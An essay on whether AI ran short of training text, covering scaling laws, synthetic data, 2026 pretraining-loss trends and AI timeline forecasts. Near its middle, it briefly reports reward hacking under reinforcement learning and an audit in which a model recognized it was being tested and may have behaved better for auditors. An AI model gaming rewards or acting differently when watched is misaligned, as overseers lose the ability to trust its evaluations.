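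These experiments show that models trained with the standard recipe learn far less from a fixed amount of text than they could, which makes sense because labs designed the recipe when text was abundant. The experiments are weaker evidence of how much a frontier lab would gain. Kim used 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, and the claim that the gains persist at larger scale is an extrapolation.

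### Text written by models

A lab can also have one model write training text for the next, but errors may build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for several generations. Unusual content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive nonsense. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor.

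No lab has a reason to throw away its human text, so the experiment tests an unlikely procedure. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, and the models did not collapse. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the error grows with every generation if synthetic data replaces the old data, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its original value if the data accumulates.

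A lab facing a shortage needs synthetic text that teaches the model something, as well as avoiding collapse. The safest approach is to have a model reword existing documents, so that the facts still come from people. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a model with 7 billion parameters rewrite web pages in several styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. *Rephrasing the Web* reports that training on a mixture of the original and rewritten pages reached the same quality about three times faster than training on the original pages alone.

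The Chinese company Moonshot compared rewording directly with repetition in its *Kimi K2* report (2025). Its researchers tested how well a model recalled facts after training on the same knowledge in three forms:

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Each fact appeared in training equally often in all three cases, so the improvement came from the variety of wording. The gain was modest, and none of the versions contained new facts.

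Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models to compare synthetic text with ordinary web text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third reworded text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on reworded text was no faster than training on web text. Training only on model-written "textbooks" gave a clearly higher loss on many kinds of text. On this evidence, synthetic text can add to the supply of human text but can't replace it.

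Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, is a partial exception. According to its technical report (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024), synthetic text made up 40% of its training mixture, and GPT-4o wrote much of that text. Phi-4 still beat GPT-4o on some tests. It scored 80.4% on a test of competition mathematics, where GPT-4o scored 74.6%, and 56.1% on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 50.6%. In these subjects, a lab can check answers and discard the wrong ones, so the text it keeps is better than the typical output of the model that wrote it. Phi-4 remained much weaker than GPT-4o at recalling facts, which a lab can't add by checking answers.

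### Images, audio and video

Some of what people have recorded isn't text. Speech is the easiest part of this to use, because a lab can transcribe it. The *New York Times* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to help train GPT-4. At 150 words a minute, a million hours comes to 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens, which is less than half a percent of the 3.2 trillion that nostalgebraist counted.

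Pictures and video hold much more raw data than text. Villalobos's team estimated the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens in images and 1,350 trillion in video, depending on how finely a model divides them into tokens. That data won't necessarily help a model with language. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained over 250 models on pairs of data types, including text, images, speech and code, for *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. In small models the two types competed for capacity, and the model did worse on each than if it had trained on that type alone. The competition faded as models grew, and at 30 billion parameters a model trained on both speech and text beat models trained on only one of them. So other media can help at large scale, but nobody has shown that video can replace good prose token for token.

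### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

By late 2024, prominent researchers were describing the shortage as a fact. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that the field had reached "peak data". In an OpenAI discussion of GPT-4.5 the following spring, the researcher Daniel Selsam said that compute was growing much faster than data, and that data would become the bottleneck for the standard way of training models.

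*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss, which it calls "log-perplexity", of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). For almost three years after that, OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception.

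A shortage of text would produce a plateau like that one, but the plateau ended. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. GPT-4 gives a typical correct token a probability of about 40%, compared with 47% for Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

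This is strong evidence against the view that progress in pretraining had stalled. Under an ordinary scaling law, each further reduction in loss requires more compute and data than the last. If both grow steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly, but OpenAI's fell much faster than that.

The result is weaker evidence about text. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code. The company keeps this code out of training so that no model can have memorized it, as Weights & Biases, which makes software for training models, explained in an article on GPT-4.5. Because a computer can run code, a lab can have models write programs, keep the ones that pass their tests and train on those. It can't do this for history or fiction. nostalgebraist had singled out code as a field where data was especially scarce, so the result counts against that part of the essay. But the loss on code could fall steeply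 even if the supply of good prose stayed as limited as before.

Pachocki's chart also leaves out training compute and shows only dates along the bottom. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with compute instead, and noted that part of the gain may come from choices such as how much code to put in the training mix. A model trained on a larger share of code will predict code better even if it has learned nothing more from the rest of its data. Without figures for compute, token counts and the makeup of each training set, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from new text, synthetic text, repetition or better algorithms.

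The size of the break is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it. OpenAI also switched to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the figures don't correct for this, the later models are predicting longer tokens, which is harder, and the early progress was faster than it looks. The acceleration would then be smaller, but it would still be there.

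gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power came through at once. On this account, data caused neither the plateau nor the sudden fall.

Anthropic's figures give some support to gw. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The test text differs from OpenAI's, so the levels aren't comparable, but the trends roughly are. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April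 2026, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The rate of decline roughly doubled between those two periods, from about 0.020 a year to about 0.043.

Both companies' losses have been falling by 18% or 19% a year since early 2026. Before that, Anthropic's fell by about 7% a year and OpenAI's by 2% or 3%. The difference between a twofold and a sevenfold acceleration therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's slow earlier pace. But Anthropic also sped up, and its pretraining had not stalled in the same way, so catching up can't be the whole explanation.

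### Where the supply stands

The leading American labs don't publish how much text they use, but compute gives a rough idea of how much they need. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 18 trillion tokens, roughly half of what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro and a small fraction of the estimated 300 trillion. If compute for the strongest public model had grown as Villalobos's team projected, training it would have required several times more tokens.

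Labs seem to have found other uses for their chips. Kaplan attributes the modest size of these runs to very fast progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he also explained that much of Anthropic's compute goes into experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data. In one example of greater efficiency, Magic's researchers matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute, 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, by making dozens of changes to the model, the training procedure and the choice of data. Magic does not list a token count, but it almost certainly used much less text than V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens, because training on that many with so little compute would require a model that used fewer than a billion parameters per token.

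AI has not run out of training text. The forecasts that high-quality text would be gone before 2026 were wrong in the sense that mattered, because labs kept improving their models. The estimate that the public stock will be used up in about 2028 can't be tested yet. Labs may still run out, particularly if they overtrain heavily, and Patel and Han leave open whether synthetic data can sustain pretraining after that. They have no particular reason to think it can't, but they consider the question crucial because better data has been the larger source of progress in their experiments.

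### Would a shortage have slowed AI down?

The plateau at OpenAI is a test of what the essay's more hopeful readers expected. Whatever its cause, pretraining at the company hardly improved for a long stretch, which is the effect a shortage of text would have had. Its models improved anyway, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

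机器之心 gives each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four models and the third-highest score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Loss fell faster during 2026, but METR found no matching acceleration in capability scores.

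A shortage of text might also have pushed labs toward methods that are harder to make safe. Kaplan raises this objection to Pachocki's proposal that labs pace themselves by limiting pretraining loss, and it applies equally to a limit caused by a lack of text. A lab that can't improve pretraining will take a weaker base model and apply more reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can lead the model to chase scores or cheat. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training and then audited them for misaligned behavior. The score, where lower is better, was 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, then 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

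Kaplan calls this preliminary. One reason to doubt it is that Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognizing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors than it would elsewhere. Stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because it lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. It is unclear which effect on safety is larger, so people concerned with AI risk can't assume that a shortage of text would have made AI safer.

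## Did it make advanced AI look closer or further away?

People who read DeepMind's paper in 2022 revised their timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a given level, such as matching humans at most work) in both directions. Some expected advanced AI sooner, because the same computing power had produced a better model. Others expected it later, because training would soon need more text than anyone could supply. Nardo tried to sort out the arguments that September, in a report written during a six-hour paid work trial with Epoch AI. The report lists eight ways the finding might change a forecast and ranks them by confidence. The early exhaustion of text comes first, and the hope that new algorithms would learn more from each token comes last.

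### Better models at once

The simplest argument for shorter timelines was that labs could immediately improve their models by adopting DeepMind's ratio of training data to model size, so every later milestone should arrive a little earlier.

But forecasters already expect training methods to improve, so a single improvement should change a forecast only if it is bigger than expected. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve, and they range from six to eight months. At those rates, ordinary progress would produce the corrected gain for PaLM, a factor of 1.7, in about five or six months. The result therefore gave people who already expected that pace little reason to change their forecasts, though it did give a reason to anyone who thought training methods had little room left to improve.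 The case for changing a forecast also looked stronger in 2022, when the printed constants made the gain seem about twice as large.

Nardo also considered an argument for the opposite conclusion. Taken at face value, DeepMind's formula predicts worse performance than Kaplan's. For a model with Chinchilla's size and training data, Kaplan's formula predicts a loss of about 1.69, and DeepMind's, as printed, predicts about 1.94. With 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text, the predictions are about 1.19 and 1.75. The two teams used different text, so the predicted losses aren't strictly comparable, but the gap clearly widens with scale.

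This is a poor reason to expect slower progress. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible loss term, so it would have failed at large scale even if DeepMind had not corrected it.

### Had labs neglected text by mistake?

How easily labs could achieve the gain depended on why they had trained on so little text. If Kaplan's law had misled them, they only had to change their plans. If text was harder to get than chips, DeepMind's recipe required more of the scarcer input, and timelines to advanced AI should perhaps lengthen.

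Soon after the paper came out, readers asked whether it made advanced AI look closer or further away. It was fairly clear that neglecting training data had been a mistake, at least up to 2022, because DeepMind had trained Gopher on only about an eighth of the text it had collected. But that doesn't settle how hard further progress would be once labs had used the text they already had.

### The 45 models

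To see what labs had really been doing, Nardo took a public database of machine-learning models and picked out 45 language models, published between January 2018 and August 2022, for which it gave both parameters and training tokens. Total compute had grown about 6.8-fold a year. Nardo then worked out how fast parameters and tokens would have grown if labs had divided the same compute according to either law:

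| | Yearly growth in parameters | Yearly growth in training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The 45 models | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Kaplan's law | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| DeepMind's fitted formula | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |

Labs had followed neither law. Nardo found this somewhat surprising, since most researchers had accepted Kaplan's. Timing may partly explain the labs' behavior, because the data begin two years before Kaplan's paper.

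Nardo expected labs to switch to DeepMind's proportions from April 2022. By the fitted equations, the typical new model would shrink from about 51 billion parameters to about 17 billion and train on roughly twice as much text. After that, model size would grow more slowly than before and data more quickly. Nardo also assumed that the 3.2 trillion tokens nostalgebraist had counted were all the text available. Labs would then run out of text in December 2023, instead of May 2025 on the old trend. From then on, any extra compute would have to go into parameters, so the switch would eventually lead to larger models.

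These dates apply to a typical model, not the largest ones. PaLM used more than 30 times the compute that the trend line predicts for April 2022, and would have needed 6.7 trillion tokens by the formula Nardo used. On those assumptions, the leading labs had run out of text about 20 months before December 2023.

Labs hadn't run out of text, because the web held far more than nostalgebraist had counted. The prediction Nardo was most confident in failed because it relied on that low count, not because the reasoning was wrong. The prediction that labs would shift from adding parameters to adding text was right, though they used far more text per parameter than DeepMind's ratio called for, to make their models cheap to run.

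Nardo had worried about another cost that DeepMind's calculation leaves out, the cost of the data. A lab has a budget in dollars, so the problem it really faces is to

minimize L(N, D), provided that FLOPs(N, D) + Cost(D) = budget

with the cost of collecting D tokens expressed in units of compute. If each further token costs more than the last, the best plan has more parameters and less text than the compute-optimal one. That is sound, but for most of the next four years web text stayed cheap enough, and running costs pushed labs the other way.

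Gwern made a related forecast in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in May 2022. He predicted that parameter counts in "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, would peak with PaLM, and that labs would fully train models of PaLM's size and find new abilities in them. The first prediction covered only dense models, so it didn't rule out growth in other kinds. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, puts the largest models at the time at roughly 5 trillion parameters, about nine times PaLM. But the big open models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models, so the prediction about dense models may well have held among leading systems.

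### One weakness, two conclusions

Few people disputed that language models need much more text than people do. Nardo assumed that a person takes in 100,000 words a day for 50 years, or about 3.7 billion tokens. (The report's footnote mistakenly gives about 5 million, as a reader pointed out.) Chinchilla trained on nearly 400 times that many tokens.

Nardo thought this should shorten timelines. Under Kaplan's law, the main limit on models was their number of parameters, and there was no particular reason to think they could manage with fewer, because the human brain has far more connections than any model of the time had parameters. Under DeepMind's law, the main limit was data. The brain shows that language can be learned from much less data, so algorithms had a lot of room to improve.

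Felix Hofstätter replied that this could just as well make timelines longer, because progress would now depend on new ideas, which are harder to count on than a growing supply of chips. Nardo answered with an analogy. A friend running a marathon reaches the halfway point in an hour and a half, and you guess she will finish in four hours. Then you hear she has been running with her shoelaces untied. You should now expect a faster finish, because her time so far is more impressive than it looked and she will probably notice and tie them.

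A commenter called Paradiddle objected that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody knew how to make a language model learn as efficiently as a person, and research programs can stall for a long time because one idea is missing. This is a good objection, but the comparison with people does show that current methods are far from the best possible ones, so better methods could achieve much more. It gives no information about when somebody will find those methods, so it doesn't support any particular timeline.

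Jacob Cannell started from the same comparison and concluded, in a comment on Nardo's report, that the existing approach would never reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do about as wide a range of things as a person) because it was "vastly too data-inefficient" to scale that far. He took Chinchilla mainly as a reason to trust scaling laws less. nostalgebraist similarly came to see language models as a less likely path to general AI. The gloomiest readers believed that the field had nearly exhausted both its text and its cheap computing power, and that nothing much better would come along until someone invented a new kind of computer.

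Cannell and Nardo could both be right, because Cannell's claim was about the methods of 2022 and Nardo's was about whatever would replace them. They disagreed about how long the replacement would take. On that question, optimists about progress had one decent piece of evidence, that labs had hardly tried to use less data because they had never needed to.

### How much was memory?

Cannell also worried that models trained on the whole internet had probably seen many of the tests researchers used to measure them, and that more training text would make this worse. If so, some of the progress that people were extrapolating came from models recalling test material.

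The commenter Noosphere89 replied that if models only memorized, their parameters would have to grow in step with their data. Nardo makes a similar argument in the report, that Chinchilla is evidence against the view that language models are glorified lookup tables. As stated, this argument doesn't quite work, because DeepMind found it optimal for parameters to grow in step with data. Growth rates therefore can't distinguish a lookup table from something cleverer.

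The ratio of parameters to training tokens is better evidence. At 16 bits per parameter, Gopher had about 15 bits of storage for each token of its training text, and Chinchilla had 0.8. Text takes nearly 3 bits a token even when compressed using Chinchilla's predictions. Gopher therefore had ample room to store all its training text. Chinchilla was the better model with room for perhaps a quarter of its own, so most of what it learned must have been more general than the text itself.

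As Cannell said in reply, this doesn't refute his point about tests. A model can learn general patterns and still memorize a few thousand exam questions, which is enough to make its exam score unreliable.

### Are human brains undertrained?

Another argument for shorter timelines applied DeepMind's rule to the human brain. If large language models had too many parameters for their data, perhaps brains do too, since they have an enormous number of connections and people hear relatively few words. A machine trained in the right proportions might then need far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses to match a person. This mattered to people who used the size of the brain to estimate how large an advanced AI would have to be, as Cotra did with her biological anchors.

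The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each one counts as a parameter, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for 2,000 trillion training tokens. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, one ten-millionth of that amount. Under the same rule, 200 million tokens would suit a brain with only 10 million synapses.

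Evolution may have favored size over data because a long childhood is dangerous. A lab pays the same to double either one. For an animal, doubling the brain takes more food, while doubling the learning takes a childhood twice as long, which gives predators twice as long to eat it before it has any offspring. The same effect appears in Nardo's budget equation, where expensive data makes it worthwhile to buy more parameters.

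But the numbers are so extreme that they count against the whole comparison. With the refitted constants, DeepMind's formula predicts that a model with 100 trillion parameters and 200 million training tokens would have a loss of

L = 1.817 + 0.007 + 1.917 = 3.74

which means giving a typical correct token a probability of about 2%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. This is a wild extrapolation, but it suggests that a Transformer with the size and reading of a teenager would be close to useless. Teenagers are not, so brains must follow some other law.

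A related hope is that models will learn from less data simply by getting bigger. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses DeepMind's formula to show how little this can achieve. Take a compute-optimal model and let its parameters grow without limit. The parameter penalty vanishes, so the lab can cut the training text until the token penalty has grown to fill the gap. The text shrinks by a factor of

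(1 + β / α)^(1 / β)

where α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens. This is about 8.5 with the printed constants and 7 with the refitted ones, whatever the size of the original model. (The essay rounds to 10.) The largest models of 2026 train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times what a person hears and reads while growing up. Size could account for a factor of 7 or so.

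People commonly give two reasons for thinking the comparison is unfair to the machines. The first is that people also learn from sight and touch, which brings their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf grow up just as intelligent, so most of this data can't be essential. The second is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. But the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while a large model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution may have found an excellent learning method, but the genome is too small to store the results of much learning.

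The prediction that fewer parameters would be enough has held up better than the reasoning behind it. The largest models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the number of synapses in the brain, and they can do a great deal of skilled work. They gained this ability by training on vastly more data than a brain does, as the Chinchilla rule recommends for a machine.

### Did anyone tie the shoelaces?

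By 2026, labs had mostly worked around the problem. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) says that from 2022 to 2024, labs built larger models and trained them on more and better data, while the core training methods and architectures stayed essentially the same. Larger changes to architectures and optimizers began to appear around 2025. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says it is unclear whether models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and argues that labs mainly widened the range of training data.

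That counts in Paradiddle's favor. Small-scale experiments suggest that large improvements are possible, but four years after Nardo's report the human advantage is still enormous.

Even so, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI capability around the time labs introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Labs were also using much more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. All of this happened within a few months, so the causes are hard to separate.

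A commenter called ESRogs had described something very like this in 2022, under Nardo's report. ESRogs suspected that labs would get around the shortage by having models generate training data, and that this needn't be circular if an evaluation step threw out the bad examples. ESRogs compared the idea to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works in much the same way, with the model making hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. It uses compute to produce data, so there is much less reason to think that a shortage of text would delay advanced AI.

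However, it doesn't let models learn from less data. A model must already have some chance of solving a problem before a checker can reward it, so labs pay specialists to write worked examples in field after field. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the companies that supply them earn billions of dollars a year. Labs now do pay the data costs that Nardo wanted to include in the budget, though more for expert work than for web pages.

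Cannell's verdict on the 2022 recipe is hard to judge because labs changed the recipe before anyone found out how far it would have gone. His premise has held up, but it matters less than he thought for many kinds of work. It would be impractical to train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can train a model that way once and then sell its work in billions of sessions. The inefficiency still matters for jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and people disagree about how many jobs do. One of Epoch AI's measures, built from machine-learning puzzles that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that labs hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

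### Which abilities first, and for whom?

Nardo was more confident about the order in which models would master tasks than about when they would do so. If data is the constraint, models should first master the tasks that have the most data. The report's example comes from MMLU, a 57-subject exam. A lab can generate unlimited problems in elementary mathematics but not in high-school biology.

This has turned out largely right. Reinforcement learning has had its most prominent successes in mathematics and programming because a computer can produce problems and check the answers. Robotics is the clearest contrasting case. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but *The data black hole at the center of AI* reports that millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended jobs on their own. Driving is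 similar. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and even counting 16 years of ordinary experience, that is at least a thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

Nardo used the same principle to make a more worrying prediction, that AI would probably learn to do capabilities research before alignment research, because many orders of magnitude more has been published on making AI more capable. In that case, alignment researchers could not count on AI to help them in time. Nardo's remedy was to compile and expand a dataset of alignment research.

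The conclusion may be right, but probably not because of the number of papers. The most important factor since 2022 has been whether a lab can check the result. A researcher who changes a training method can measure the loss the next day, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a model would behave well once it no longer detects signs that anyone is watching. Better tests would help with that more than additional alignment papers, which would do little.

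The last of these predictions was about who would benefit. Once public text ran out, Nardo expected an advantage for companies with large private stores of it, such as Facebook, Google and Apple, and a disadvantage for OpenAI, DeepMind and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. Governments willing to seize their citizens' data would gain as well, so China would do better than the European Union. ESRogs objected that Google owned DeepMind. Nardo replied that little information seemed to pass between them, since Google had trained PaLM without DeepMind's results. (Strictly, as another reader added, they were sister companies under Alphabet.)

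Most of this did not happen. OpenAI and Anthropic went on to build some of the strongest models in the world, though neither had a search engine or social network to draw on. DeepMind's supposed handicap disappeared when Google merged DeepMind with Google's own AI laboratory after the success of ChatGPT. Public text didn't run out when predicted, so the conditions that the prediction assumed never arose. Anyone with enough money could also buy the expert examples that labs came to want.

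Data has also proved hard to keep exclusive. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. It suggests that this is because competitors can train on a published model's answers, and so copy much of what the model learned from its owner's data. Architecture and training techniques are harder to copy from a model's answers, so competitors catching up this quickly is what we would expect if data drives progress.

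This undercuts the one hopeful political argument in Nardo's report, that limits would be easier to agree on because only about a dozen organizations held huge private collections of text and they all knew of one another. An agreement among them would do little to restrain a company that can get the benefit of their data by asking their models questions.

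## How was the scaling law built into forecasting models?

Most of the 2022 arguments about timelines were informal, but two forecasting models used a scaling law in their calculations, so a change in the law changed their results. Cotra's biological anchors report used Kaplan's findings to estimate how much data a brain-sized model would need, and DeepMind's correction of Kaplan raised that estimate. Epoch AI's Direct Approach used DeepMind's formula to estimate how much compute it would take to write like a human expert. That estimate fell when the constants in DeepMind's formula were later corrected.

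### Cotra's brain-sized model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, or TAI, which means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody had built such a system, so she took its likely size from the one working example of general intelligence, the human brain. Her main formula is

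training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute needed to run the model for one "subjective second", a second of thinking at human speed. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the state of AI designs in 2020. P is the number of parameters. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have about the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, which gave about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size.

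H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next token takes about a second. Handling a customer's phone call takes a few minutes at most, and Cotra thought the horizon for learning that job would be even shorter. But evolution selected people for how they fared over years, and if an AI needs similar abilities, each data point might have to cover years of experience. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three cases. She also tried three other ways of estimating the compute requirement from biology.

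| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human lifetime | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ |
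| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, up to 32 years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Training GPT-3 had taken 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cotra combined compute figures with forecasts of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that this gave a roughly 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

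### What changes if data must keep pace with size

The scaling law enters through α. According to the *Two-year update*, the report had data growing as P^0.8, based largely on Kaplan's results, whereas DeepMind had shown that it should grow as P. A commenter there gives the report's median requirement as 22 trillion data points. That fits the short-horizon case, which has a typical horizon of about 32 seconds:

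10¹⁶ × 32 × 22 trillion ≈ 7 × 10³⁰

How much the new exponent adds depends on the model size at which the old and new laws agree. If they agree at the size of GPT-3, the brain-sized model is about 1,700 times larger, so its data requirement rises by a factor of 1,700^0.2, or 4.4. If Cotra's model instead follows the full rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the requirement is 6,000 trillion data points, about 270 times the original 22 trillion. Most of that increase comes from the low level of the old law, which gives a model the size of GPT-3 only about 57 billion data points. In both cases compute rises by the same factor as data. Training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year in recent years, and at that rate a factor of 4.4 takes about a year to make up and a factor of 270 takes four.

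The factor of 270 is probably too high, since a model of a given size may become useful with much less data than the compute-optimal amount.

### Cotra's 2022 update

By August 2022, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI had moved from 2050 to 2040, and she put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%. She lists Chinchilla among the reasons for longer timelines, which she says were much weaker than the reasons for shorter ones.

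Cotra's main reason for shorter timelines was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, particularly in science. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. If developers were ten years from building an AI scientist, automation that sped up their work tenfold would cut that to one year. A model that only had to do AI research might also manage with short horizons, because code is plentiful and gives quick feedback. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. That correction alone outweighs the 4.4-fold increase from the new exponent.

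Some readers were baffled that she treated Chinchilla, a more efficient way to train models, as a reason to expect advanced AI later. One pointed out that anyone who preferred the old method could still use it. Another commenter replied that the effect on the forecast depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. DeepMind's law, they said, raises the data and compute needed to train a brain-sized AI with the best ratio of data to parameters, but lowers the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

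Under the refitted formula, an ordinary language model with 300 trillion parameters trained on 22 trillion tokens, as Cotra's original numbers suggest, would have a loss about 0.032 above the irreducible level. A model with 7 trillion parameters trained on 104 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with a ninth of the compute. (Both are far outside the range of DeepMind's experiments.) The objection therefore succeeds unless brain size matters for some reason other than the loss it makes possible.

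A different input caused a larger error in the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra came close on spending and on computation per dollar, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centers. But she had algorithms improving by 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150. Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent the least time on this component. Chinchilla was itself one of the algorithmic improvements she had underestimated, so it raised her compute requirement through one term of the model and helped lower it through another.

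### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecasting method that doesn't use the human brain as a reference point. It assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's work from an expert's, the AI is as good as the expert. *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis, illustrates this with chess. If a grandmaster would need to see 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and most games end in under 100, then the program plays like a grandmaster. Barnett and Besiroglu applied the idea to scientific papers because they thought AI was most likely to transform the economy by automating science.

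The link to the scaling law is a piece of information theory. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person, and how likely the model, would be to write each possible next token. The judge reads some text by a person. Each token is evidence about the author, and its strength is

log(probability under the human) − log(probability under the model)

The average of the first term is −E, where E is the irreducible loss, assuming that E really is the unpredictability of human writing. The average of the second, with its minus sign, is the model's loss, L. So each token supplies L − E of evidence on average. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the judge needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The number of tokens required is therefore about

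k = 2.2 / (L − E)

By DeepMind's printed constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the irreducible level, so an ideal judge would catch it after 9 tokens. With the refitted constants the excess is 0.16, and the judge would need 14. (The derivation also assumes that the statistics of language stay constant over a long text, which is a standard simplification.)

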